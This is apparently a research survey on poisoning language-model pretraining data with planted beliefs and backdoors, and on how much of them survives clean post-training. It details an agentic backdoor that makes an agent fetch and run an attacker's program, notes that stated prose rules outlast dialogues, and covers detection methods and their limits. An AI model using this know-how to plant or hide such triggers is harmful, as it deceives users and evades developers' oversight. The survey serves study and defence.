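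The number of test questions allows a rough estimate of chance variation. With three preferences and 20 questions each, there are 60 questions. If each counts as a win for one brand or the other, 2.6 points correspond to one or two questions. A single score near 50% would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 6.5 points. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, because most of their answers will agree. But if one answer in ten changed at random, the standard error of the difference would still be about 4 points.

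The actual noise may be lower, because the scores may average a finer quantity than wins and losses, such as the relative probability of the two answers. Sixty wins and losses can produce only multiples of 1.67 points, and many published scores, such as 55.3% and 73.9%, are not such multiples. A table in the paper also labels the scores "preference probability", although the text describes a count of preferences.

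For comparison, SFT alone moved the clean models' scores by 1.2 to 1.9 points, up in four model sizes and down in the fifth. Of the six effects that remained in the two largest models, two are at most 1.9 points, and the other four are larger but less than twice that.

The one sign that some effect survived is that, at all five sizes, the clean model scored lower after SFT than all three of its poisoned counterparts. If SFT had removed every trace of the poison, the clean model would score lowest of the four about a quarter of the time at each size, and at all five sizes only about once in a thousand. This assumes the runs are independent and equally variable, which is only roughly true. For the two largest sizes alone, the chance is one in 16, which is weak evidence.

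The decline in retention with model size is better supported. If each effect after SFT were off by 2 points in either direction, retention at the highest poisoning rate would be between 29% and 51% in the smallest model and between 3% and 24% in the largest. But the difference between 4% retention at 709 million parameters and 14% at 1.3 billion could easily be due to chance. So could the finding that 0.1% poison left a smaller effect than 0.01% in both of these models.

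### Plainer text and the change of format

The main results come from poison written as a transcript between a user and an assistant. A filter could easily remove such text from a web corpus, so Graf and colleagues tried two less conspicuous formats. One marked the question and answer with "Q" and "A", and the other had no labels. In the base models, all three formats worked about equally well, with effects between 17.4 and 20.7 points at 0.1% poison. After SFT, the effects were as follows.

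| Model size | User and assistant labels | Q and A labels | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +7.4 | +8.1 | +9.0 |
| 150M | +5.6 | +4.6 | +7.7 |
| 260M | +4.9 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| 709M | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| 1.3B | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |

Text without labels had the largest effect in the two smallest models and a negligible effect in the two largest. An attacker who wants to evade filters may therefore have less influence on the finished assistant, at least with texts of this kind.

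Part of the decline may come from a change in test format. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the same format as its poison, but tested the models after SFT in a new chat format, so the wording around the question changed along with the training. Testing the post-SFT models in the original format would separate the two effects, but the paper does not include that test.

The paper is also inconsistent about how new the test questions were. Its main text describes 60 handwritten question-and-answer pairs for each preference, but an appendix describes 20, each in three formats. If the appendix is right, some test questions may have had the same content as the poison, which would inflate the effects in the base models and lower retention.

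### Why the first study may have found stronger persistence

The two experiments share a basic design but differ in nearly every detail. The per-comparison and per-text figures for Zhang and colleagues are estimates.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 604M to 7B | 65M to 1.3B |
| Pretraining tokens | 100 billion at every size | about 2.6 to 52 billion |
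| Planted comparisons per model | 100 | 1 |
| Poison rate per comparison | about 0.001% | 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% |
| Repetitions of each text | about 500 | about 13 to 26,000 |
| Chat formats in the poison | 5 | 1 per model |
| Post-training | SFT and DPO | SFT |
| Post-training data | OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF | chat and safety parts of Dolci |
| Held-out questions | 1,000 | 60 |

Model size alone cannot explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues report a consistent bias in the poisoned models, with no clear trend by size for this attack, and they tested models with 604 million and 1 billion parameters, among others. Graf and colleagues found almost nothing left at 709 million parameters, which is between those two sizes.

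DPO is also an unlikely explanation. It gave the models in the first study an additional round of clean training, which should have weakened the planted beliefs if it had any effect. The difference in the amount of poison should also have had the opposite effect, since the first study used a smaller share per comparison than the second study's two higher rates.

The post-training data is a stronger candidate. Dolci is a newer collection, and it may have changed the models more than OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF did. Neither paper states how many tokens its SFT used, so the amount of clean training could differ greatly. It is also uncertain which data the first study used. The code Zhang and colleagues released prepares SFT data from a folder named "tulu-hh-rlhf-mix", which suggests that at least one version used Tulu, another instruction collection, instead of OpenAssistant.

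Learning the comparisons in five chat formats may also have helped the models in the first study carry a preference over to a sixth. The models in the second study saw only one format each. They also saw each text far more often at the higher poison rates, which may favour memorising the wording over learning the preference.

The studies also differed in length of pretraining. Zhang and colleagues' 604-million-parameter model trained on about 166 tokens per parameter, four times as many as any model in the second study, but their 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 14. If longer pretraining made beliefs more durable, persistence should have fallen sharply across these sizes, and Zhang and colleagues describe no such fall.

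A direct test would apply the second study's SFT to the first study's poisoned base models. Zhang and colleagues announced plans to release 105 model checkpoints, including those from before post-training, so this test would not require new pretraining.

### Later tests with reinforcement learning

No published experiment appears to follow a planted belief from pretraining through reinforcement learning. The closest experiment tested a backdoor instead. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. They then turned each into an agent that carries out tasks by writing computer commands. Post-training consisted of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with automatically checked results.

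The attack was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which can occur naturally on some computers. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if at least one of the model's 32 attempts contained the malicious command. With this trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

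DPO and reinforcement learning thus changed little after SFT, as expected, since their training data was clean and unrelated to the trigger. Data from these stages would also rarely involve a preference between car brands, but no one has measured whether such a preference survives them equally well.

With the file-path trigger, the backdoor's final success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%, the opposite of the trend for beliefs. Hu and colleagues gave every size the same corpus and the same amount of poison, whereas Graf and colleagues increased both with model size. The opposite trends may therefore reflect this difference in design as well as the difference between a backdoor and a belief.

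Hu and colleagues also compared poisoned text that showed the attack as a dialogue, as Zhang and colleagues had done, with text that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note that a certain path now runs a certain command. In the largest model, after all of post-training, the file-path attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when written as prose and 3.2% when written as dialogue. Both belief studies used questions and answers, even where Graf and colleagues left out the labels. If plain statements are also better at planting beliefs, a more skilful attacker could achieve more than either study measured.

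In this experiment, the base models rarely produced the command because they had not yet learned the chat format of the test. The backdoor became visible only after SFT taught them that format. Retention computed from these scores would be far above 100%, which shows how much a base-model score can depend on the wording around the question.

The study's results also varied between training runs. With the rare-string trigger, the success rate after SFT averaged 13.1% over three runs that differed only in their random seed. One run reached 22.5%, so the other two averaged about 8%. If belief experiments vary roughly as much in relative terms, a single run per setting is a weak basis for comparing model sizes.

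None of these three studies included midtraining, but one informal report on planted beliefs in a much larger model does. It comes from a reader's comment on *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research about planting false facts with model-written documents. The commenter's team trained Nemotron 3 120B on such documents after midtraining and before SFT. According to the comment, the finished model acted on the planted facts and was as capable as a version without them.

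The comment includes no figures, but its result would be surprising if the decline that Graf and colleagues found continued with size. The method may explain this, since the documents came in a concentrated block just before SFT. In Apollo Research's own experiments with the technique, a standard run used about 9,600 documents totaling 20.5 million tokens, all consistent with one invented set of facts. An attacker who can only post on the web can't control when the documents appear in training or how concentrated they are.

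## Why clean post-training removes some planted beliefs and leaves others

Clean post-training removed most of a planted brand preference in one experiment and left a planted backdoor intact in another. Researchers have suggested several reasons why planted content might survive. Post-training data may rarely cover the planted subject, or post-training may change how a model answers more than what it has stored. A claim stated as fact may last longer than an answer learned by imitation. Models may also drift back towards what they learned in pretraining. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

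### Whether post-training touches the planted subject

The idea that clean training does not change behaviour that it never triggers comes from research on backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to write insecure code under one specific condition, then gave them standard safety training that never included that condition. SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour) all failed to remove the backdoor. They had planted it by fine-tuning finished models, so their result left open whether text on the web could plant a backdoor that also survives safety training.

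Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give the idea a mathematical form. Let $S$ be the share of a model's answers that have some trait, such as being safe or positive in tone. For a small step of SFT, they derive a change of roughly

$$\Delta S\;\propto\;\pi^{+}\pi^{-}\left(F_{\text{drive}}+F_{\text{rebound}}\right),$$

where $\pi^{+}$ is the probability of an answer with the trait and $\pi^{-}$ the probability of one without it. $F_{\text{drive}}$ is the pull of the new training examples, and $F_{\text{rebound}}$ is a reaction that depends on the model's current answers. Both forces include a factor for how much training on one text changes the model's predictions about another. If lessons in Python barely affect predictions about printers, both forces are close to zero and a preference for one printer brand stays where it was.

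The post-training data that Hu and colleagues used fits this account, although half of their main SFT set taught the skill that the backdoor misuses. That set had about 135,000 examples, half on command-line work and half general, and was supplemented with about 15,000 safety examples. DPO used 9,369 pairs of safety answers, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks. The backdoor still worked afterwards, so training on related material was not enough to remove it. Similarly, Tian and Rizoiu's false capitals survived training on unrelated text, but true statements about the same countries suppressed them.

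The brand preferences are harder to explain this way. Graf and colleagues used general chat and safety data for SFT, which is unlikely to contain many comparisons of Citroen and Renault. Yet at the highest poison rate, SFT removed between 60% and 96% of the effect. General training in how to answer comparison questions, for instance by treating both sides fairly, may shift a preference without mentioning either brand. The published tables average over all three preferences. Separate results would help, since vaccines probably come up in safety data more often than Citroen and Renault do.

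### Changing the manner of answering

If SFT mostly teaches a style, a model could stop expressing something it still stores. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an artificial setting where they controlled every training text. They trained 135-million-parameter models on facts about an invented world of compounds and health effects, then used SFT to teach the models to answer ordinary questions and refuse requests to cause harm.

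All the models refused direct harmful requests after SFT. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, a model whose pretraining corpus had contained softened versions of the harmful statements gave unsafe answers 62.0% of the time, and a model whose corpus had contained no such statements did so 43.2% of the time. The second model must have inferred the harmful answers from the harmless facts. SFT had taught both models to withhold the information but had not removed it.

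The experiment supports only part of the case, because a model that learns to decline questions about California and Texas has not learned which is larger. More generally, *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can stay compatible with the internal representations of the models they came from.

SFT changed how Hu and colleagues' largest model responded but did not remove its backdoor. Before SFT taught the model the agent's chat format, two of its three training runs produced the planted behaviour on fewer than 5% of test prompts in that format, and the third on 85%. After SFT, all three did so on more than 83%.

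If that explanation were complete, the brand preferences should also have survived SFT. The models may have tied the preferences to the form of the text, in which case the change to chat format would have hidden the preferences without erasing them.

### Stated rules and demonstrated rules

In the clearest comparison of two ways to plant the same content, Hu and colleagues tested a rule stated in ordinary prose against the same rule shown in sample dialogues. With the more effective of the study's two triggers, the stated rule kept its strength in the largest model through DPO and reinforcement learning, while the demonstrated rule had little effect at any stage.

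The study's main success rates are best-of-32 figures, which count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 answers contains the planted behaviour. If a prompt has a probability $p$ of producing it in a single answer, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

A 1% chance per answer becomes 27%, and a 10% chance becomes 97%. This measure suits an agent that encounters a trigger many times, where an attacker needs to succeed only once. A planted belief usually matters in a single answer to a single user, so the average rate per answer is the better measure. The table gives both measures for the same trigger after reinforcement learning.

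| Model size | Stated, best of 32 | Stated, per answer | Demonstrated, best of 32 | Demonstrated, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |

Counting single answers instead of using the best-of-32 measure roughly halves the headline figure but increases the advantage of stating the rule. In the largest model, the rate per answer was 48.7% after SFT, 48.3% after DPO and 50.9% at the end, so the best-of-32 measure was not hiding a decline.

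Hu and colleagues suggest, as "one possible explanation", that a dialogue teaches the model a pattern of response, which clean chats can easily overwrite. In their account, a statement teaches something closer to a belief, which the model can apply in any format and which clean chats do not correct.

The experiment does not establish this explanation. The planted rule links a fixed condition to a fixed output and, unlike the Texas claim, is not a claim about the world. The test checked only whether the output appeared, not whether the models would say the rule was true or draw conclusions from it. The models had learned more than a list of examples, since the backdoor worked about as well on instances of the trigger that had not appeared in the poison (92.0%) as on familiar ones (92.2%). But Hu and colleagues leave open whether anything that can't be reduced to a memorised string would last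 as long.

It is also unclear whether post-training overwrote the demonstrated rule. In the largest model, the rule's best-of-32 rate was 0.0% before SFT and 3.3% after it, and barely changed from then on, so no stage shows a strong behaviour being lost. The dialogues used different chat formats from the finished agent, so the rule may never have transferred to the agent's format. Testing the base models in the dialogues' formats would distinguish failure to transfer from removal. The documents that stated a rule were also more varied in style than the dialogues, which could explain part of the gap.

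### Drift back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general reason why early learning lasts. They call it elasticity, a model's tendency to return, after further training, to the distribution of text it learned in pretraining.

Their argument treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. Let $\gamma_1$ measure how badly the model compresses a large pretraining dataset $D_1$, and $\gamma_2$ how badly it compresses a small post-training dataset $D_2$. Now add a little unrelated data, $l$ times as much as there is in $D_2$. Under certain assumptions about how the data is distributed,

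$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},$$

where $\Theta$ means equality up to constant factors. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger, the model's fit to the post-training data worsens about 1,000 times faster.

In this equation, a dataset's protection comes from its size, so a planted belief may not be protected even though it comes from pretraining. The poison is a small part of the pretraining corpus and, counted as a separate dataset, could easily be smaller than the data used for SFT. The theorem also describes a model trained on all the datasets together, so it ignores their order, although several experiments have found that models remember recent text best.

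Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. For the first, they saved three successive checkpoints during SFT and trained each on answers generated by another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which they interpreted as resistance to moving away from pretraining. Some of the gaps are tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Earlier checkpoints may also generate more predictable text, which would lower the loss without any such resistance.

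For the second, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more of the first training lost its effects faster at the start, then the decline levelled off. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. This shows how quickly opposing data undoes fine-tuning, but clean post-training does not usually oppose anything in particular. Ji and colleagues also say they did not test elasticity systematically across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

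Huang and colleagues explain the same rebound without giving pretraining a special role. In the simplest case of their theory, where training on one text affects only predictions for the same text,

$$F_{\text{rebound}}=-\pi^{+}\sum_i(\tilde\pi^{+}_i)^2+\pi^{-}\sum_j(\tilde\pi^{-}_j)^2 .$$

The sums run over possible next tokens and measure how concentrated the model's choices are among answers with the trait ($\tilde\pi^{+}$) and without it ($\tilde\pi^{-}$). When nearly all answers have the trait and use similar words, the negative term dominates and further training tends to reduce the trait. The reverse happens when nearly all answers lack the trait, so further training tends to increase it. The theory predicts that this rebound is stronger after training on less varied data, and experiments on safety training were consistent with that.

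This suggests that a planted preference learned from a few texts repeated many times should be easier to remove than one learned from many different texts. That is an extrapolation, because Huang and colleagues studied traits acquired in fine-tuning. Their theory also predicts that a trait that seems to have disappeared will return faster than it first appeared if the model is trained on the relevant data again.

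### Dispositions that lasted through SFT and DPO

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether the effects of pretraining data survive preference training. They tested whether descriptions of AI systems in that data affect how a model behaves when told it is an AI, rather than whether a planted fact or backdoor persists. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Some models also received synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and acted either well or badly.

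Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning it serves the AI's own goals against its developers' intentions. The researchers wrote the synthetic documents around 2,671 of the questions and held back another 1,503, which came from a textbook. All models then went through the same SFT, on about 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO.

The table shows the share of misaligned choices on the first group of questions. Retention here compares each model with the baseline model in the first row.

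| Added documents | When added | Base model | After SFT and DPO | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 44.7% | 34.9% | – |
| AI behaving well | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 61% |
| AI behaving well | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 28% |
| AI behaving well | Final 1 billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% | 45% |
| AI behaving badly | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | reversed |
| AI behaving badly | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 43% |
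| AI behaving badly | Final 1 billion tokens | 73.5% | 45.7% | 38% |

Retention varies with the wording of the test. The base models' prompts identified them as an AI, but the table's post-training figures come from a test without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question). When the post-trained models received an instruction identifying them as an AI assistant, retention for good behaviour planted throughout rose from 61% to 81%.

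Most of these effects are much larger than what remained of the brand preferences after SFT, and one likely reason is the amount of planted text. The planted documents spread throughout training totaled about 5.5 billion tokens, compared with roughly 4 billion for SFT. The post-training data also had little to do with the planted subject. Its safety examples were mainly about users' harmful requests, while the test questions were about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Tice and colleagues say this mismatch is why the best-behaved models became slightly worse in post-training.

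Differences between the models on tests of personality traits, such as narcissism, mostly disappeared in post-training. More surprisingly, the model in the fifth row of the table, which was trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining, ended up better behaved than the baseline. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But the model was already making fewer misaligned choices early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on the same kind of documents, so part of the improvement came before post-training. Each condition had only one training run, so chance could also have contributed.

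In public discussion of an early draft, one reader asked whether the persistence came from the order of the data or from its content. The reader proposed fine-tuning a finished base model on the same number of documents, then applying the same post-training, and expected similar persistence. The reader also suspected that the documents worked because they resembled the test questions.

The last-minute runs in the table come close to the proposed test, but they used a tenth of the documents. For good behaviour, they support the reader's view, since their 15.2% is close to the 13.2% reached by training throughout. For bad behaviour, whether the final effect was harmful or beneficial depended on timing. On resemblance, the documents about good behaviour worked equally well on the held-back questions, cutting misaligned choices in the base model from 40% to 6%. But those questions concern the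 same kinds of risk, and stories about kindly AI characters, which resembled the test much less, had far weaker effects.

Tice and colleagues also tested elasticity directly by training the finished models on a further 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. If the models were elastic, this training should have moved them back toward the rates they had before post-training, but they stayed near the rates they had after it. In the early draft, some models had returned to roughly the rates they had before post-training after about 120 million tokens of similar training. The later test carries more weight because it used six times as much data on a revised set of models, but the disagreement shows that language models do not dependably drift back in this way.

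### Why prose did worst in one study and best in the other

Graf and colleagues found that text without dialogue labels left almost no effect in their two largest models, while Hu and colleagues found that plain prose lasted best. These findings conflict mostly in terminology, because the unlabelled text in the first study still consisted of questions and answers. That study therefore did not compare statements with demonstrations.

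The difference between its formats is also small. Averaged over all five model sizes, the effect after SFT was 4.3 points with user and assistant labels, 4.4 with "Q" and "A", and 3.7 without labels. A gap of a few points at any one size is likely within the noise.

Variety in the planted texts is a good candidate explanation for why the brand preferences nearly vanished and the backdoor did not. The brand preferences came from 40 short texts, which the larger models saw thousands of times each, while the backdoor came from roughly 500,000 different documents. Wei and colleagues' result with reworded biographies supports this explanation, as does the theory of Huang and colleagues, at least for the wording of the preference. Variety may be necessary for planted content to last, but it was not sufficient in Hu and colleagues' experiment, where the dialogues were also varied and still failed.

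The type of content probably matters as well. Everything else the model has read about aircraft can counteract a preference for Boeing, as can any habit of balance it learns in SFT, but nothing comparable counteracts a rule that links an arbitrary condition to an arbitrary output.

The two studies also measured different stages. Graf and colleagues compared models only before and after SFT. Hu and colleagues have no usable score from before SFT, so their evidence of persistence covers only DPO and reinforcement learning. Both results would hold if SFT causes most of the loss of planted beliefs and the later stages cause little. Those later stages were also mild. DPO used a fortieth of SFT's learning rate, and reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, far fewer than a developer of commercial agents would use.

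### Whether larger models keep more

The two studies also differ on the effect of model size. In one, larger models kept less of a brand preference, while in the other they ended up with a stronger backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues likewise found backdoors most persistent in their largest models, and Ji and colleagues found a faster rebound in larger models. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear trend with size for beliefs.

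In the first study, larger models saw each planted text more times, which might explain why less of the effect remained in them after SFT. The published scores include models of different sizes with similar repetition. The 65-million-parameter model at a poison rate of 0.1% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.01% both saw each text about 1,300 to 1,400 times. Their effects before SFT were similar, at 18.6 and 17.6 points, but after SFT 7.4 points remained in the small model and 2.7 in the large one. At about 130 to 140 repetitions, 5.5 points remained in the small model and 1.5 in the large one. Each gap is no larger than the probable noise, but the small model kept more of the effect in both comparisons, so repetition alone does not seem to explain the decline.

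These results are also evidence against elasticity as an explanation. Graf and colleagues used the same SFT recipe at every model size, while the pretraining corpus grew twentyfold. Elasticity would therefore predict more resistance in the larger models, but they showed less.

Larger models finish with stronger backdoors, possibly because they learned the rule better in pretraining rather than because they retained more of it. Over the stages that Hu and colleagues could measure, from the end of SFT to the end of reinforcement learning, the best-of-32 rate went from 14.2% to 13.1% in the smallest model, from 55.9% to 51.9% in the middle one and from 92.0% to 92.7% in the largest. All three kept more than 90% of their rate at the end of SFT, so size made little difference to how much of the backdoor was lost at these stages.

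The trend is also less regular than the averages suggest. Final success rates for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs, and the lowest is below the best run of the smallest model. In one additional run at each of the three sizes, Hu and colleagues used their less effective trigger, planted 50,000 documents, and increased the corpus with model size, as Graf and colleagues had done. The final rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. The 20.8% is more than twice the highest rate that models of the same size reached with about ten times as many planted documents, so differences between runs can be larger than the effect of size.

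## Telling an erased belief from one that is only unexpressed

A model that gives the true answer after post-training may have lost the planted claim, or it may still hold the claim and use it in other tasks. Likewise, a model that gives the false answer may have learned only to repeat a phrase. Retention scores compare two answers to a direct question, so they cannot distinguish these cases.

Tian and Rizoiu tested whether models with planted false capitals also used them in a task that required knowing the capital but didn't ask for it directly. They built a game with eight city cards, including a country's true capital and the planted one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers, so only the model's answers can change the pick.

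With 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in nearly every direct test. But only 2.7–21.3% of games ended on the false capital's card, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than after training on true statements. With 500 statements, the direct test missed part of the effect. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, countries for which the model preferred the true capital in the direct test accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its pick moved from the true capital to the planted one. The same comparison between two clean models gave about three such games.

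A model can also pick wrongly without holding a hidden belief. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu retrained poisoned models on the true capitals until the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. These models then picked the right card in 10.8% of games, slightly below chance, while clean models with the same retraining reached 88.4%. But only 25 of 825 games ended on the planted capital. The yes-or-no answers were close to random, so the training had damaged the models' use of the facts without leaving a consistent false belief. An indirect test therefore has to check whether the errors point towards the planted claim.

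### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

Most research on how deeply models hold planted facts uses synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the technique behind Apollo Research's experiments. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with several paragraphs describing a world in which the false fact is true, including its background and consequences. A language model lists kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then proposes specific examples, writes them and revises them.

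For each fact, the researchers generate 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, at a total cost of roughly $80. They mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train a finished chat model on the mixture, using the next-token objective from pretraining. Each synthetic document starts with a marker that the model reads but is not trained to write. The marker makes the model less likely to mention the fact in unrelated conversations.

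Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two other methods. One was a system prompt written to make the false fact convincing. The other was AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that a subject leads to a new answer, for example so that the best temperature for baking a cake becomes 450°F instead of 350°F. They planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, in four groups:

- events after the model's training data ends
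- false versions of earlier news
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

### Distant reasoning and resistance to challenge

To test whether a model used a planted fact, the researchers set tasks that depended on it indirectly. For the planted cake-baking temperature, they asked for smart-oven code, safety rules for a bakery kitchen and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false temperature. Both prompting and SDF produced answers that fitted the planted facts, though less reliably for egregious ones. AlphaEdit often taught the model one consequence of a fact but not the others, which is close to teaching it to repeat a phrase.

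The next tests challenged the belief directly. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that asserted the planted fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, and AlphaEdit also did poorly. SDF models mostly kept it and often defended it, except for some egregiously false claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

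Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, with instructions to look for contradictions, and found that longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the planted beliefs. The model changed its position during its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

Pressure tests matter because a model can pass simpler tests by pretending to hold a belief. When the researchers told an unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true, it scored well on open questions and multiple choice but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

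It is not always clear whether a model is pretending or believes what it says. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, gave Google's Gemini model various roles. When the role came from a standard honesty test, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always ended it. But when a system prompt said that Gemini was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself. They expect similar problems in establishing what fine-tuned models believe.

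### What makes the documents effective

In another test, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that contradicted the invented world, mentioned the fact only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders, then had a model fix different faults separately. Removing contradictions and stating the fact more directly strengthened the belief substantially, while making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

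Apparent credibility also made little difference. Results were the same whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none, although replacing technical language with plain language weakened some results. Even a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and false reduced belief only in the egregious facts. An attacker may therefore gain little from imitating a reputable source, except in getting pages past the filters used to build the corpus.

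With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, generating them from a wider range of instructions deepened the belief. It greatly increased indirect use of the fact but barely changed the answers to direct questions. Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences with only 40 short texts, so even the high scores before SFT may have reflected shallow learning.

Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, and egregious facts needed more. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in success between facts on most tests. Larger models held the planted facts at least as firmly as smaller ones, unlike the brand preferences after SFT. The two results are compatible because these experiments included no post-training after the planting.

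### Looking for the belief inside the network

As a model reads a statement, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to tell from those numbers whether the statement is true:

$$P(\text{true}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ contains a weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Researchers choose $w$ and $b$ so that the formula gives high values for known true statements and low values for known false ones. They then apply it to the planted claim without changing the model.

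Slocum and colleagues trained such a probe on 200 general-knowledge questions. They counted a fact as successfully planted if the probe rated the false version true and the true version false. SDF did well on this test for most facts, but so did prompting, whose effects often collapsed under challenge. A positive result from such a probe is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief.

To build stricter probes, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, added 20 facts they had not planted, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics to classify the remaining one. These probes recognised most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier news. Even when a probe recognises a falsehood, it may be responding to something other than the model's disbelief. For example, the synthetic documents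 used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this difference.

Probes can also fail when the wording or the model's role changes in simple ways. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain factual statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer, but in layers 4–10 they classified negated statements the wrong way round. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a standard truth probe performed close to chance when the model played a character who denies facts. Reading the activation at the end of the model's turn, instead of at the end of the statement, markedly improved the probe's performance.

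### Traces of narrow training

A probe needs a claim to test, whereas an auditor may not know what someone planted. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for planted material by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

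$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right),$$

where $i$ numbers the texts and $j$ the position of the token. They then translated this difference into words and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. With a model trained on the false baking advice, a request for a joke produced text about baking cakes.

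The researchers studied 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had false facts planted by SDF. A GPT-5 agent that received these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. When every training document concerns baking, a model can predict them better by slightly favoring baking-related text in every context. Mixing in unrelated web text removes that advantage. Adding 4,000 web pages to 40,000 synthetic documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of both, the agent no longer identified the subject on average.

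The planted belief weakened too, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B, where the smallest dose of web text reduced the trace to the level of an untrained model. The belief weakened much less in the other two models, so a belief can remain after the trace has mostly gone.

This makes the method unpromising for web poisoning. In Graf and colleagues' main experiments, ordinary text outweighed the poison by at least 1,000 to 1, while Minder and colleagues tried ratios only up to 2 to 1. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the planting, and no trained clean copy exists when the poison is spread through pretraining.

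### A worked example

The Texas claim shows how the tests work together. An auditor could test for the belief in four ways:

- ask directly which state is larger
- offer "Texas" and "California" as multiple-choice options and compare their probabilities
- ask how many rain gauges Texas would need to have one for every ten square miles, which is about 26,900 with the true area and 12,200 with the area that Zhang and colleagues' chatbot gave
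- apply a probe, trained on unrelated facts, to "Texas is larger than California" and to the reverse

The table gives hypothetical patterns of results. "Planted" means that the result fits the false claim, and "true" that it fits the real areas.

| Direct question | Multiple choice | Estimate | Probe | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Planted | Planted | Planted | The model holds the claim and uses it |
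| Planted | Planted | True | True | It repeats a phrase |
| True | True | Planted | Planted | It holds the claim but no longer states it |
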